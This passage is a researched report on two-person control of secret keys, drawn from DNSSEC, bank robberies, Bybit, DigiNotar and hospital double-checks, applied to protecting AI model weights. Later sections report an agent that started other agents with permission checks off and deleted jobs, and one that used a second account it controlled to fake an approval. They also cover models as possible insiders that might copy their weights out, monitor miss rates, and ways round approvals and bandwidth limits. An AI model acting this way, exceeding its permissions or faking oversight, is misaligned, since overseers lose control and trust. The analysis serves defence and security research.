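The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Its top level, the root zone, lists the operators of .com, .org and so on. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the list, and all of these signatures depend ultimately on one key, the root key-signing key (KSK). Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, keeps this key in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, PTI staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use it. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each ceremony produces three months of signatures.

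PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to take part in activating an HSM, and enough of them to stay while it is active. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them are needed to rebuild it. Both groups come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes the other barriers.

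| Step | People required | Absences that prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness | Everyone in either role |
| Reach the HSMs and activation cards | One safe controller from each of two pairs | Both members of one pair |
| Activate an HSM | Three of seven crypto officers | Five officers |
| Rebuild the key for the backups | Five of seven share holders | Three share holders |

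Using the key normally takes at least seven people. PTI's target is a chance of less than one in a million that enough of them are dishonest to misuse it, assuming each person has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest. With seven officers and two pairs of safe controllers, the chance for those roles alone is about 1 in 28,000. Including the administrator and the witness lowers it to about 1 in 1.4 million if three people hold each of those two roles. Appointing a fourth person to each as another stand-in would raise it to about 1 in 810,000, which misses the target.

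The officers' quorum offers less protection against PTI itself. The activation cards are stored in deposit boxes in PTI's safe, and the officers have only the physical keys to those boxes. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers cannot attend and the signatures are about to expire, staff are to film themselves drilling the boxes open. This emergency access is reasonable for a key that the whole internet depends on. But if a cloud host stored a developer's activation cards in the same way, the host could unlock the weights without the developer's consent.

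The ceremonies have run into trouble at least twice. In one case, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), staff found a faulty security mechanism on a safe in California the day before the ceremony planned for 12 February 2020, and IANA, the function that PTI runs, postponed it. On 15 February, Davies (2020) wrote in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers were installing a new lock and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC. No key holder was missing, so a calculation based only on people would leave out this kind of failure.

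The next ceremony was due in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some volunteers had withdrawn and others could not get flights, so in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, written at the end of March, Davies (2020) was not highly confident of reaching the normal quorum. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who would act for them at the ceremony on 23 April. Three officers are enough for a quorum, so the staff could then form one on their own. PTI also changed its policy that month to let a ceremony produce signatures further ahead. Holders of a key to AI weights could similarly approve several weeks of server starts in advance if they expected to be unavailable.

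Routine precautions now include a reserve date. Foley (2026), a key manager at IANA, scheduled a ceremony for 12 August 2026 and set aside the following day as well. PTI also makes the holders of the backup shares prove every year that they still have them. It does not use a new key until every copy has safely arrived, and it treats the key as compromised if it loses track of any copy on the way. A developer could likewise confirm that every holder has a working share before encrypting anything with the key.

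PTI can also replace the root key. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, reports that a new key took over on 11 October 2026 and that the old one is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. After that, computers that follow the change should no longer trust signatures made with a stolen copy of the old key.

### The cryptographers' lost election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers and directors with Helios, an online voting system. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two trustees could secretly read the ballots. After the vote, two trustees supplied their decryption shares, but the third had irretrievably lost their private key, a loss that IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could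 decrypt the result, so the association cancelled the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December.

A 3-of-3 split has a copy threshold of three and a stop threshold of one. On the assumptions in the table above, the chance of theft would be 0.0008 percent, but the chance of loss would be about 14 percent. IACR said it would switch to 2-of-3 and give trustees a written procedure. Any two trustees could then read the votes, but losing one key would not void the election. Even trustees working for an association of cryptographers lost a key without any attack, so a developer should take the risk of loss at least as seriously as the risk of collusion.

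IACR could ask its members to vote again, but how easily a developer could recover depends on which copy of the weights it has locked. If a 2-of-2 split fails at a customer's site, the developer can encrypt another copy and send it, so a low stop threshold causes some delay. If all the remaining copies, including the master, are encrypted under the lost key, the developer loses the model. The master copy therefore needs a split such as 3-of-5, with regular tests of the shares, even if the developer uses a stricter split for the copies it sends out.

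## When two custodians are not independent

A 2-of-2 split of a key cuts the chance of theft from 2 percent to 0.04 percent only if the two holders are compromised independently. In practice, they may work for the same company, approve requests on the same software or live within reach of the same gang, so one event can compromise both.

### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Suppose each holder still has a 2 percent chance of being compromised over some period, but a tenth of that risk comes from a single event that would compromise both, such as a flaw in software they both use. The shared event has a 0.2 percent chance of happening, which leaves each holder with a separate risk of 1.8 percent. A thief succeeds if the shared event happens or if both holders are compromised separately. The thief's chance of success is about 0.002 + 0.018² = 0.0023, or 0.23 percent, almost six times the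 original 0.04 percent.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. The table extends the calculation to larger splits, assuming the shared event compromises every holder at once.

| Part of each holder's 2% risk that is shared | Theft under 2-of-2 | Theft under 2-of-3 | Theft under 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| One hundredth | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 0.23% | 0.30% | 0.21% |
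| One half | 1.01% | 1.03% | 1.00% |

With no shared risk, theft is five times less likely under 3-of-5 than under 2-of-2. With a tenth of the risk shared, the three extra holders make almost no difference, and reducing the shared risk helps much more than improving each holder's own security. Under 2-of-2, halving the shared risk lowers the chance of theft from 0.23 to 0.13 percent, while halving both separate risks lowers it only to 0.21 percent.

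Loss works the same way. If three shares each have a 5 percent chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing a 2-of-3 key is 0.73 percent. It rises to about 1.1 percent if a tenth of each share's risk comes from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a faulty model of storage device that all the holders bought. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and it could be much larger for two colleagues in the same office.

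### Two locks and one railway company

In 1855, three firms sent gold coins worth £12,000 from London to Paris in two safes. The safes went by train to Folkestone and then by ship to Boulogne, and each had two locks with different keys. In his history of two-person control, Pedersen gives two versions of who held the keys. In one, the railway company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone, so nobody could open the safes on the train. In the other, its agents in both places and the ship's captain each had a full set, so any of the three could open the safes alone.

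A career criminal got a wax impression of the London key from a railway employee. He made an impression of the Folkestone key himself, because another employee kept it in an unlocked cupboard. He therefore needed only one corrupt employee and one careless one to copy both keys. The originals never went missing, so an inventory would have shown nothing wrong. With help from inside the company, he then stole the gold between London and Folkestone. Officials in Boulogne noticed the theft when they weighed the boxes and found one about 40 pounds too light, but the case remained unsolved until the thief confessed sixteen months later to take revenge on an accomplice.

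The same company employed everyone who held a key on land and was responsible for how they kept the keys. If the Paris bank's own agent had held the Folkestone key, the thief would have had to find a weakness in two organisations. For AI weights, the equivalent is to require one approval from the developer and the other from the host or the customer. This is expensive if servers may need to start at any hour, because the second organisation has to hire and vet its own round-the-clock staff. The two organisations may also share a contractor or be subject to the same court order.

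Rotation is another remedy for collusion, though its benefit is limited. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating approval duty among different people. Six people form 15 possible pairs, so if a computer draws a new pair at random each week, two conspirators have a 1 in 15 chance of serving together that week. Over a year, they have about a 97 percent chance of serving together at least once. Rotation does prevent them from choosing the date, and it gives their honest colleagues many chances to notice preparations. It also requires training and clearance for six people instead of two.

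### Coercion of both keyholders

In November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards each held keys to the vault and knew part of its combination, which Pedersen calls a clear example of two-person control. An employee had given the robbers a key to the front door, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards and threatened them until they opened the vault. The robbers left with three tons of gold, part of a haul worth about £26 million.

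When the Northern Bank in Belfast was robbed in December 2004, two officials, one of them the other's supervisor, had keys to the vault, though Pedersen does not make clear whether it took both to open it. One gang held the junior official's family, and another abducted the supervisor's wife. Both men went to work the next day as instructed, waited until their colleagues had left at six in the evening and let the robbers in. The robbers spent two hours removing £26.5 million. One of the officials was later charged with conspiracy and acquitted.

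In both cases, the division would probably have stopped a single dishonest employee. It failed because the robbers knew whom to threaten and could reach both people at once. Keeping the key holders' identities secret would help, but colleagues usually know them, as the Brink's-Mat insider did. An owner could instead draw the day's two approvers at random each morning from a pool of six. A gang that had seized two of the six overnight would have only a 1 in 15 chance of holding the right pair.

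A duress signal is an alternative PIN or phrase that appears to work normally but alerts someone elsewhere. People whose families are in danger may be too frightened to use it. If the system supplies a useless key, the robbers will find out when the file does not decrypt, while they still have hostages. It is safer to combine the signal with a fixed delay. For example, every export of readable weights could wait 24 hours, during which an office in another city could cancel it. The approvers could then truthfully tell the robbers that they could not speed it up. The delay would also apply to urgent legitimate exports, and staff who use the signal by mistake will cause false alarms, so the owner has to decide beforehand who responds and how.

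### Three signers and one display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, three executives had to approve the transfer. The chief executive signed what he thought was a routine transfer between accounts. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to say the money was gone. S&P Global's *Bybit Hack Underlines Importance of Cyber Resilience* (2025) notes that senior staff had approved all the transfers to the attackers.

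The executives had viewed the transaction through software from a supplier called Safe. Attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had altered that software to show a legitimate transfer while the executives signed a different one. Bybit (2025) said that two outside firms had found no sign that its own systems were breached. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe, which had the opposite interest, also traced the attack to the compromised machine of one of its own developers. Sygnia, one of the two firms, also placed the probable cause in Safe's infrastructure, according to its report as quoted by DL News.

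Three people approved the transaction, but what they knew about it came from one source. More signers looking at the same display would have approved it too. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an investigator at the analytics company Chainalysis, who said the signers did not check the full details on the separate devices that held their signing keys. Bybit therefore had a second display of some kind, but the signers did not use it properly.

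The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* lists measures that would have made the theft less likely, including a delay on large withdrawals, a preview of where the funds would go, and a check of the raw transaction instead of the supplier's display. That last check is difficult because raw transactions are hard to read. A request to unlock AI weights can be much simpler. It needs to name the file's hash, the destination, the purpose and an expiry time, which fit on a small screen in plain words. The developer and the host should each display the request with software they wrote or bought separately, and the HSM should act only on the exact request both have signed.

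Separate displays require two teams to maintain software for the same job. When one team changes the format of requests before the other is ready, legitimate requests will fail. These drawbacks are modest compared with the benefit of removing a shared weakness like the one exploited in the Bybit theft. On the day of the theft, Bybit moved most of its funds out of the accounts it managed through Safe.

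### Keys that were always active

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the files that let a web browser confirm a site is genuine. Two people had to approve each certificate request. An employee in a separate room then processed it, and a server signed the certificate with a key held in an HSM. Staff could reach the server and the HSM only by passing through an outer room with two sets of doors, then using a hand scan and a PIN to enter the inner room. To activate a signing key, authorised staff inserted a smartcard into the HSM and typed a PIN.

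In the summer of 2011, an intruder got into DigiNotar's network and reached the servers without entering the room. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, identified 531 rogue certificates in its report *Black Tulip* (2012) and could not rule out more. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt that September.

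The smartcards should have been a barrier, since a server could not sign anything unless its key was active. Fox-IT found that several servers had been signing routine lists of cancelled certificates automatically, which meant that their keys were always active. It does not say that staff left the cards in the HSM, and it left open whether the system could reactivate keys after a restart without anyone present. DigiNotar had no records of when anyone had used a card, although it said that one card had stayed in a vault throughout. Whatever the cause, the intruder did not need a cardholder's help, and the two-person approval applied only to requests made by the normal route.

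DigiNotar also had a common administrator. Its certificate authorities ran on eight servers in one administrative domain. The intruder gained administrator rights over that domain and compromised all eight servers. The logs were stored on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with them, so a lack of suspicious entries was no evidence of safety.

The company discovered the intrusion through a daily check that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the back office's records of customer orders, much as the central office of record finds a missing COMSEC key by comparing records. The check had been out of order until 19 July, when it revealed certificates that the intruder had been making since 10 July. The company missed some of them, and the false Google certificate remained valid until 29 August.

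Fox-IT recommended assigning duties with competing aims, such as running the servers and maintaining the firewall, to different people, and keeping important logs on a separate system. A holder of a key to AI weights should go further and use administrators who have no rights on the other holder's system. The HSM's key should be active only when a server start is due, and each activation should be recorded outside the HSM. These measures take little effort at a site that starts 20 servers a week. A service that adds servers automatically all day would need someone constantly available with a card, and staff would be tempted to leave the key active, as DigiNotar did.

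### What nurses' second checks catch

Even with separate employers, displays and administrators, the second person may approve requests without examining them carefully. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, and studies there have measured how much the second check achieves. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked then compared what each patient received with the medical record to find errors.

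The researchers called a check independent if the second nurse verified the dose without being influenced by the first, and primed if the first nurse shared information that might sway the second, such as the expected answer. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Type of check, where policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
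| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where policy required double-checking, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors, even though an audit that counted signatures would have found excellent compliance. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. There were too few independent checks to tell whether those work better.

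The results were different for the other 1,577 doses, where nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. The potential harm from errors was also lower. One explanation is that a nurse who asks for a check has a specific doubt, so the colleague looks properly. Another is that careful nurses ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. The study was observational, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

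Other research is similarly mixed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to spot planted errors, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses, but also cited a review that found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one.

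*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives mixed evidence on whether double-checking all drugs reduces errors. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. However, units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that checked all drugs, which is hard to explain if the checks caused the difference. The units also reported their own errors, and units that look harder for errors may find more.

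A second approver of access to weights has a harder task than a nurse double-checking a colleague's work, because nurses are looking for honest mistakes, while a dishonest engineer will try to make a request look normal. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low as conditions that weaken checking. Similar conditions are familiar in any busy data centre.

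A developer can build some independence into the procedure. The system can ask the second approver to look up the site and the file's hash in the register and enter them, then compare those answers with the request, instead of showing the approver a completed request and a button. This takes time, and the nurses' double-checks averaged 6.4 minutes each. At that rate, 20 server starts a week would take about two hours of checking, but 1,000 starts a day would take 107 hours a day, or more than 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Anyone who needs that many starts will have to automate most of them and save human approval for exports and other rare events.

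Unannounced tests show whether approvers are paying attention. The owner occasionally submits a false request, such as an export to a site that is not in the register, and records whether the approver rejects it. Many tests are needed, because an approver who catches all 20 false requests could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be missing one in seven. The HSM must also refuse test requests even if the approver accepts them, because otherwise the person who runs the tests could use them to steal the weights.

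### When more guards reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can make a site less secure in three ways. In a common-mode error, one failure defeats several layers of protection, as can happen when an added guard helps the thieves. In social shirking, each guard makes less effort because others are also watching, as probably happened with the crews who handled the missiles at Minot. In overcompensation, people who feel better protected take more risks, for example by storing weights at more sites because each site now has two approvers.

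In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. Because the model was generic, it shows that the effect is possible but not how many guards a real site can add before the effect appears.

Whether an extra person helps also depends on what that person can do. If all the holders must agree, another holder makes theft harder, or at worst no easier. If any two people in a pool can approve a request, each new person adds pairs who could approve a theft. If each person has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.04 percent in a pool of two and 0.57 percent in a pool of six. It rises to 2.3 percent in a pool of twelve, which is worse than relying on one person, and to 26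 percent in a pool of fifty.

These figures overstate the danger from human conspirators, since two spies for different countries might never discover each other. They are more accurate for a single attacker who steals staff accounts and can use any two of them together. An AI developer that lets any two of its fifty infrastructure engineers approve an export may therefore have less protection than it had with one carefully chosen custodian.

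A pool of about six custodians is large enough to cover holidays and illness. Dividing it into two groups of three and requiring one approval from each, as with the Navy's two-combination safes, lowers the chance of theft from 0.57 to 0.35 percent but makes requests easier to block. If the groups belong to different employers, the division also removes some of the shared risk. The owner has to withdraw a departing member's access before adding a replacement, because otherwise rotation gradually increases the number of people with access from six to twelve.

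## Two-person authorization at AI developers

Engineers at an AI developer usually access the weights over a network, so instead of two-person integrity (TPI), developers use dual authorization, in which software waits for a second approval.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an outline of its system. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A developer that wanted to send a copy of the weights to a new inference site could fill in the details like this:

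1. The engineer signs in with the security key and submits a request that names the file's hash, the destination, the reason and the time needed.
2. The system passes the request to a second eligible employee, who signs in with another key, checks the details against the register, and approves or refuses.
3. The system issues a credential that lasts an hour and works only for this request.
4. The engineer uses the credential to start a transfer tool, which encrypts the file under a new data key and sends it to the named site. The tool cannot display the weights or send them anywhere else.
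5. The approval system and the tool each send a record to a log that neither employee can edit.
6. The credential expires, and the engineer must ask again for any further access.

The restricted tool matters more than the short expiry. At ten gigabits per second, a server can send 4.5 terabytes in an hour, so an engineer with a general-purpose credential could copy a one-terabyte model four times before the credential expired. An expiry time is more useful against someone who steals the credential later. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes other measures against stolen credentials, such as requiring hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and rejecting requests from unapproved devices or network locations.

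Two controls in the US government catalogue published by NIST require two-person authorisation. AC-3(2), as reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires two authorised individuals to approve certain privileged commands or other actions. CM-5(4) requires two qualified people for changes to certain parts of a system. The organisation lists what each control covers, so a developer could comply with AC-3(2) by requiring two approvals to delete a backup and only one to copy the weights. A customer should therefore ask to see the developer's list.

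NIST also asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. For weights, it makes sense to require two people to export a copy but let one person shut down a server or cancel a transfer.

### What the second approver misses

| | TPI for a top-secret key | Dual authorization for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the second person | Beside the first | Anywhere with a connection |
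| What the second person sees | The act | A description of the act |
| When the second person's part ends | When the key is locked away | At the approval |

If the credential gives access to a command line, an engineer can get approval to repair one file and then copy another. The approver would find out only from the log, probably after the engineer had made the copy.

Weights are usually loaded without anyone requesting access. When a server starts, it loads them through a service account, an account for software that has standing access. An engineer who can change that software could add a line that copies the weights, and the approval system would have nothing to record. Reviews of code changes therefore need to be as strict as reviews of access requests. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to use both multi-party authorization and mandatory review of production code to remove persistent,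 high-privilege access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it gave no figures.

AI agents make this harder because they often work with an employee's access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that name, describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company noticed only because the jobs were gone, a disruption that copying a file would not have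 caused.

An administrator of the approval system may also be able to act alone, by creating a second account, changing the rule to require one approval, or issuing the credential directly. Applying CM-5(4) to the approval system would require two people to create the account or change the rule, as long as no administrator can switch off that requirement alone. A split wrapping key does not depend on the administrators' rules.

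### Anthropic's commitments and practice

Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post on securing frontier models. The October 2024 plan was explicitly non-binding. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for weight access among more than 100 security controls in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to the February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for weights; a redacted passage follows. According to the commentary, the August report lists the control again, among ten whose descriptions include six redacted caveats. The public version does not show which six controls they concern.

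The current commitment is less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the specifics may change. Anthropic could therefore replace two-party approval with something it considered at least as strong. The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It has promised to complete ambitious research projects on security, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that it had begun two by April.

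All the evidence that the control is in use comes from Anthropic. Some of the company's controls could evidently be bypassed in May 2025, when its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses". Redacting the details is reasonable because they would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from knowing how many accounts are exempt or how often approvers refuse requests. At the NSA, auditors found that two-person access was weaker in practice than on paper. Anthropic did allow an outside test of a different safeguard, its monitoring of AI agents. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test of weight access would be more informative than another list of controls.

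Anthropic also claims less for its control than the Navy does for TPI. It says two-party control makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. But its ASL-3 protections are not meant to withstand "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Every employee who can submit a request like the one above is therefore outside the threat model. The second approval may still stop such a person, but Anthropic does not promise that it will. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

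### From RAND's advice to the SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 study recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, limiting outgoing data, running programmes against insider threats and having outsiders test the defences by attacking them. Developers have since adopted several of these measures at least in part. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft standard, dated March 2026, that sets requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's levels. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

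The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic employees. They do not necessarily endorse all of it, and it does not bind their employers. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. Version 0.1 of the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It includes AC-3(2) but not CM-5(4), though later versions are meant to add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

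The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within it, weight enclaves hold the weights and the few systems that need to read them, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This solves much of the approver's problem, because reviewers can examine a program before it reaches the weights instead of trying to follow a colleague's commands. The ban would also slow research, so experiments that do not need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network.

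Operations on weights need two approvers, at least one of whom must be a custodian with the highest of five vetting levels. The draft lets the developer enforce this by splitting a secret or by using an approval workflow, which is the weaker method.

All the network's hardware, and every place people use it from, must be inside a "Red Zone", a windowless, shielded area modelled on the rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone below the top vetting level, including vendors, needs a continuous escort who is at that level. The wording doesn't make clear whether one custodian and an escorted technician count as the two people. They should not, unless the technician is also vetted and knows enough to notice if the custodian does something wrong.

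At every vetting level, employees fill in a private version of the questionnaire for US government clearances. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and their references. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees must also report foreign contacts. They must give notice of travel from the fourth level up and accept limits on later jobs at the fifth.

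These rules conflict with the aim of having few custodians. Researchers who use the isolated network have to sit in a Red Zone, so each needs either top-level vetting or a constant escort. A developer with hundreds of researchers must therefore vet many people to the top level or employ many escorts. Because a large pool of approvers is a risk, the developer should let far fewer people approve weight operations than enter a Red Zone.

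Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help, whether American states' privacy laws allow the necessary monitoring, or whether suitable chips will be available in time. The draft also lets the developer's own chief security officer certify its buildings, and they ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. It gives little assurance against the developer's management. Both approvers may also work for the developer, so under this standard the developer can copy the weights without any other organisation's agreement.

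### Limits on outgoing data

A bandwidth limit protects weights without relying on an approver's judgement. If a model takes up S bytes and the connection out of the enclave carries at most B bits per second, sending the whole model takes at least 8S/B seconds. Sending one terabyte at ten megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Compressing the weights first shortens the transfer.

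Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. This may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data.

The limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. At about five bytes per token, ten megabits per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a research group or a government office. A commercial service that produces ten million tokens per second needs 400 megabits per second, which would let a terabyte out in under six hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

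A patient thief could hide the weights in ordinary traffic. A thief who used a tenth of a ten-megabit connection would need three months, but the weights might still be valuable by then. If five sites hold the same model, someone who has broken into all of them could take a fifth of the file from each and finish in under two days using the full connections. The owner therefore has to add up the limits at all sites and look for small, steady flows.

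The limit also does not protect a wrapping key, which passes through the same connection in a fraction of a millisecond, so handling keys still requires a second person.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. By August 2026 it had also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, but any connections left open still need bandwidth limits.

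### Are the cloud host's staff insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude models on their cloud services. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded sophisticated insiders. It did not specify which category a cloud host's employee would be in.

A critic argued publicly that "insider" means someone who works at Anthropic. On this reading, a team at a cloud host that stole the weights on an executive's orders would count as a corporate espionage team. The host controls the building and the access records, and the critic thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract weights from a running server. If so, Anthropic was in breach of its own policy, however unlikely such a theft was.

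Anthropic's staff replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and that the May 2025 change had excluded this threat. One of them argued that people with authorised access are insiders whoever employs them, and doubted that these hosts have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He later said that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Few of a host's employees have that access, so the critic replied that the exclusion would not cover most of them and Anthropic would have to protect against them. The Anthropic employee thought such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights but was not certain.

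The critic's reading of the 2025 text seems better, because the text lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and attaches its definition of insiders to that phrase. The February 2026 report repeats the definition without mentioning cloud hosts, so it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders and approval controls for model deployments. But if the host's managers run those controls, they may also be able to override them. A government customer should ask for a list of the roles at the host that can access a running server, and have the contract state whether the developer's protections are meant to stop people in those roles.

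### An AI agent as one of the two approvers

An AI agent could review access requests at any hour and read every line of an attached script in seconds. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and by August 2026 it had automated the review of changes to infrastructure code. Neither practice lets an AI approve access to weights, though some infrastructure code may control the service accounts that load them.

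Anthropic's February 2026 report offers some evidence of how well AI catches bad actions. In its tests, a model that monitors coding agents caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks and 98 percent of 46 examples from outside researchers. A tired colleague might miss more than 9 percent. But if each attempt has an independent 9 percent chance of success, someone who can try eight times has a better than even chance of getting through. Each refusal should therefore alert a person, and the requester should not be able to simply reword and resubmit the request.

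The larger problem is whether the AI itself can be trusted. Thiergart and colleagues treat models as possible insiders, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their draft does not yet contain measures specific to this threat. Anthropic's policy also includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor. A model that approves access to its own weights would be guarding something it might try to take. If the requesting agent runs on the same model, a single hidden instruction could exploit a weakness they may share.

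An agent may also be able to supply both approvals. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026 proposed a harmful change to an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. An agent could get past any approval system that only checks for two different accounts in the same way.

An AI agent should not count as one of the two approvers for weights. If it did, one dishonest employee could get a copy by deceiving or manipulating the agent. If an agent also made the request, no person would be needed. Both approvals should require someone to touch a physical security key, so that an agent running on an employee's laptop cannot approve a request while the employee is away.

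An AI can still be useful as a third reviewer that can block a request but not approve it. Copying the weights would still require two people, though the AI would wrongly refuse some requests. The two people should record their own decisions before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may rely on its answer, as a second nurse may rely on the first.

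## Keeping custody divided while the model runs

However a developer divides the key to its weights, custody is no longer divided once a server loads the weights unencrypted into its accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. An administrator who can read the accelerators' memory can then copy the weights without a share of the key or anyone's approval.

There are four main ways to keep the weights from such a person. The chips can deny access to their own operator, several parties can compute together on weights that stay split into shares, each party can hold a different part of the model, or a sealed device can store the weights and do the computing. Chips that deny access to their operator are already on sale, while the sealed device is probably several years away.

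### Releasing the key after attestation

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its administrators, should not be able to read. The chip can also prove to outsiders what is running there. When the program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation, and a certificate from the chip maker shows that the key is genuine.

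Suppose a developer and a government customer each hold one share of a wrapping key, and a cloud host runs the server. A start could go like this:

1. The server loads the serving software into a TEE, which generates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private.
2. Each holder sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, both random numbers and the new public key.
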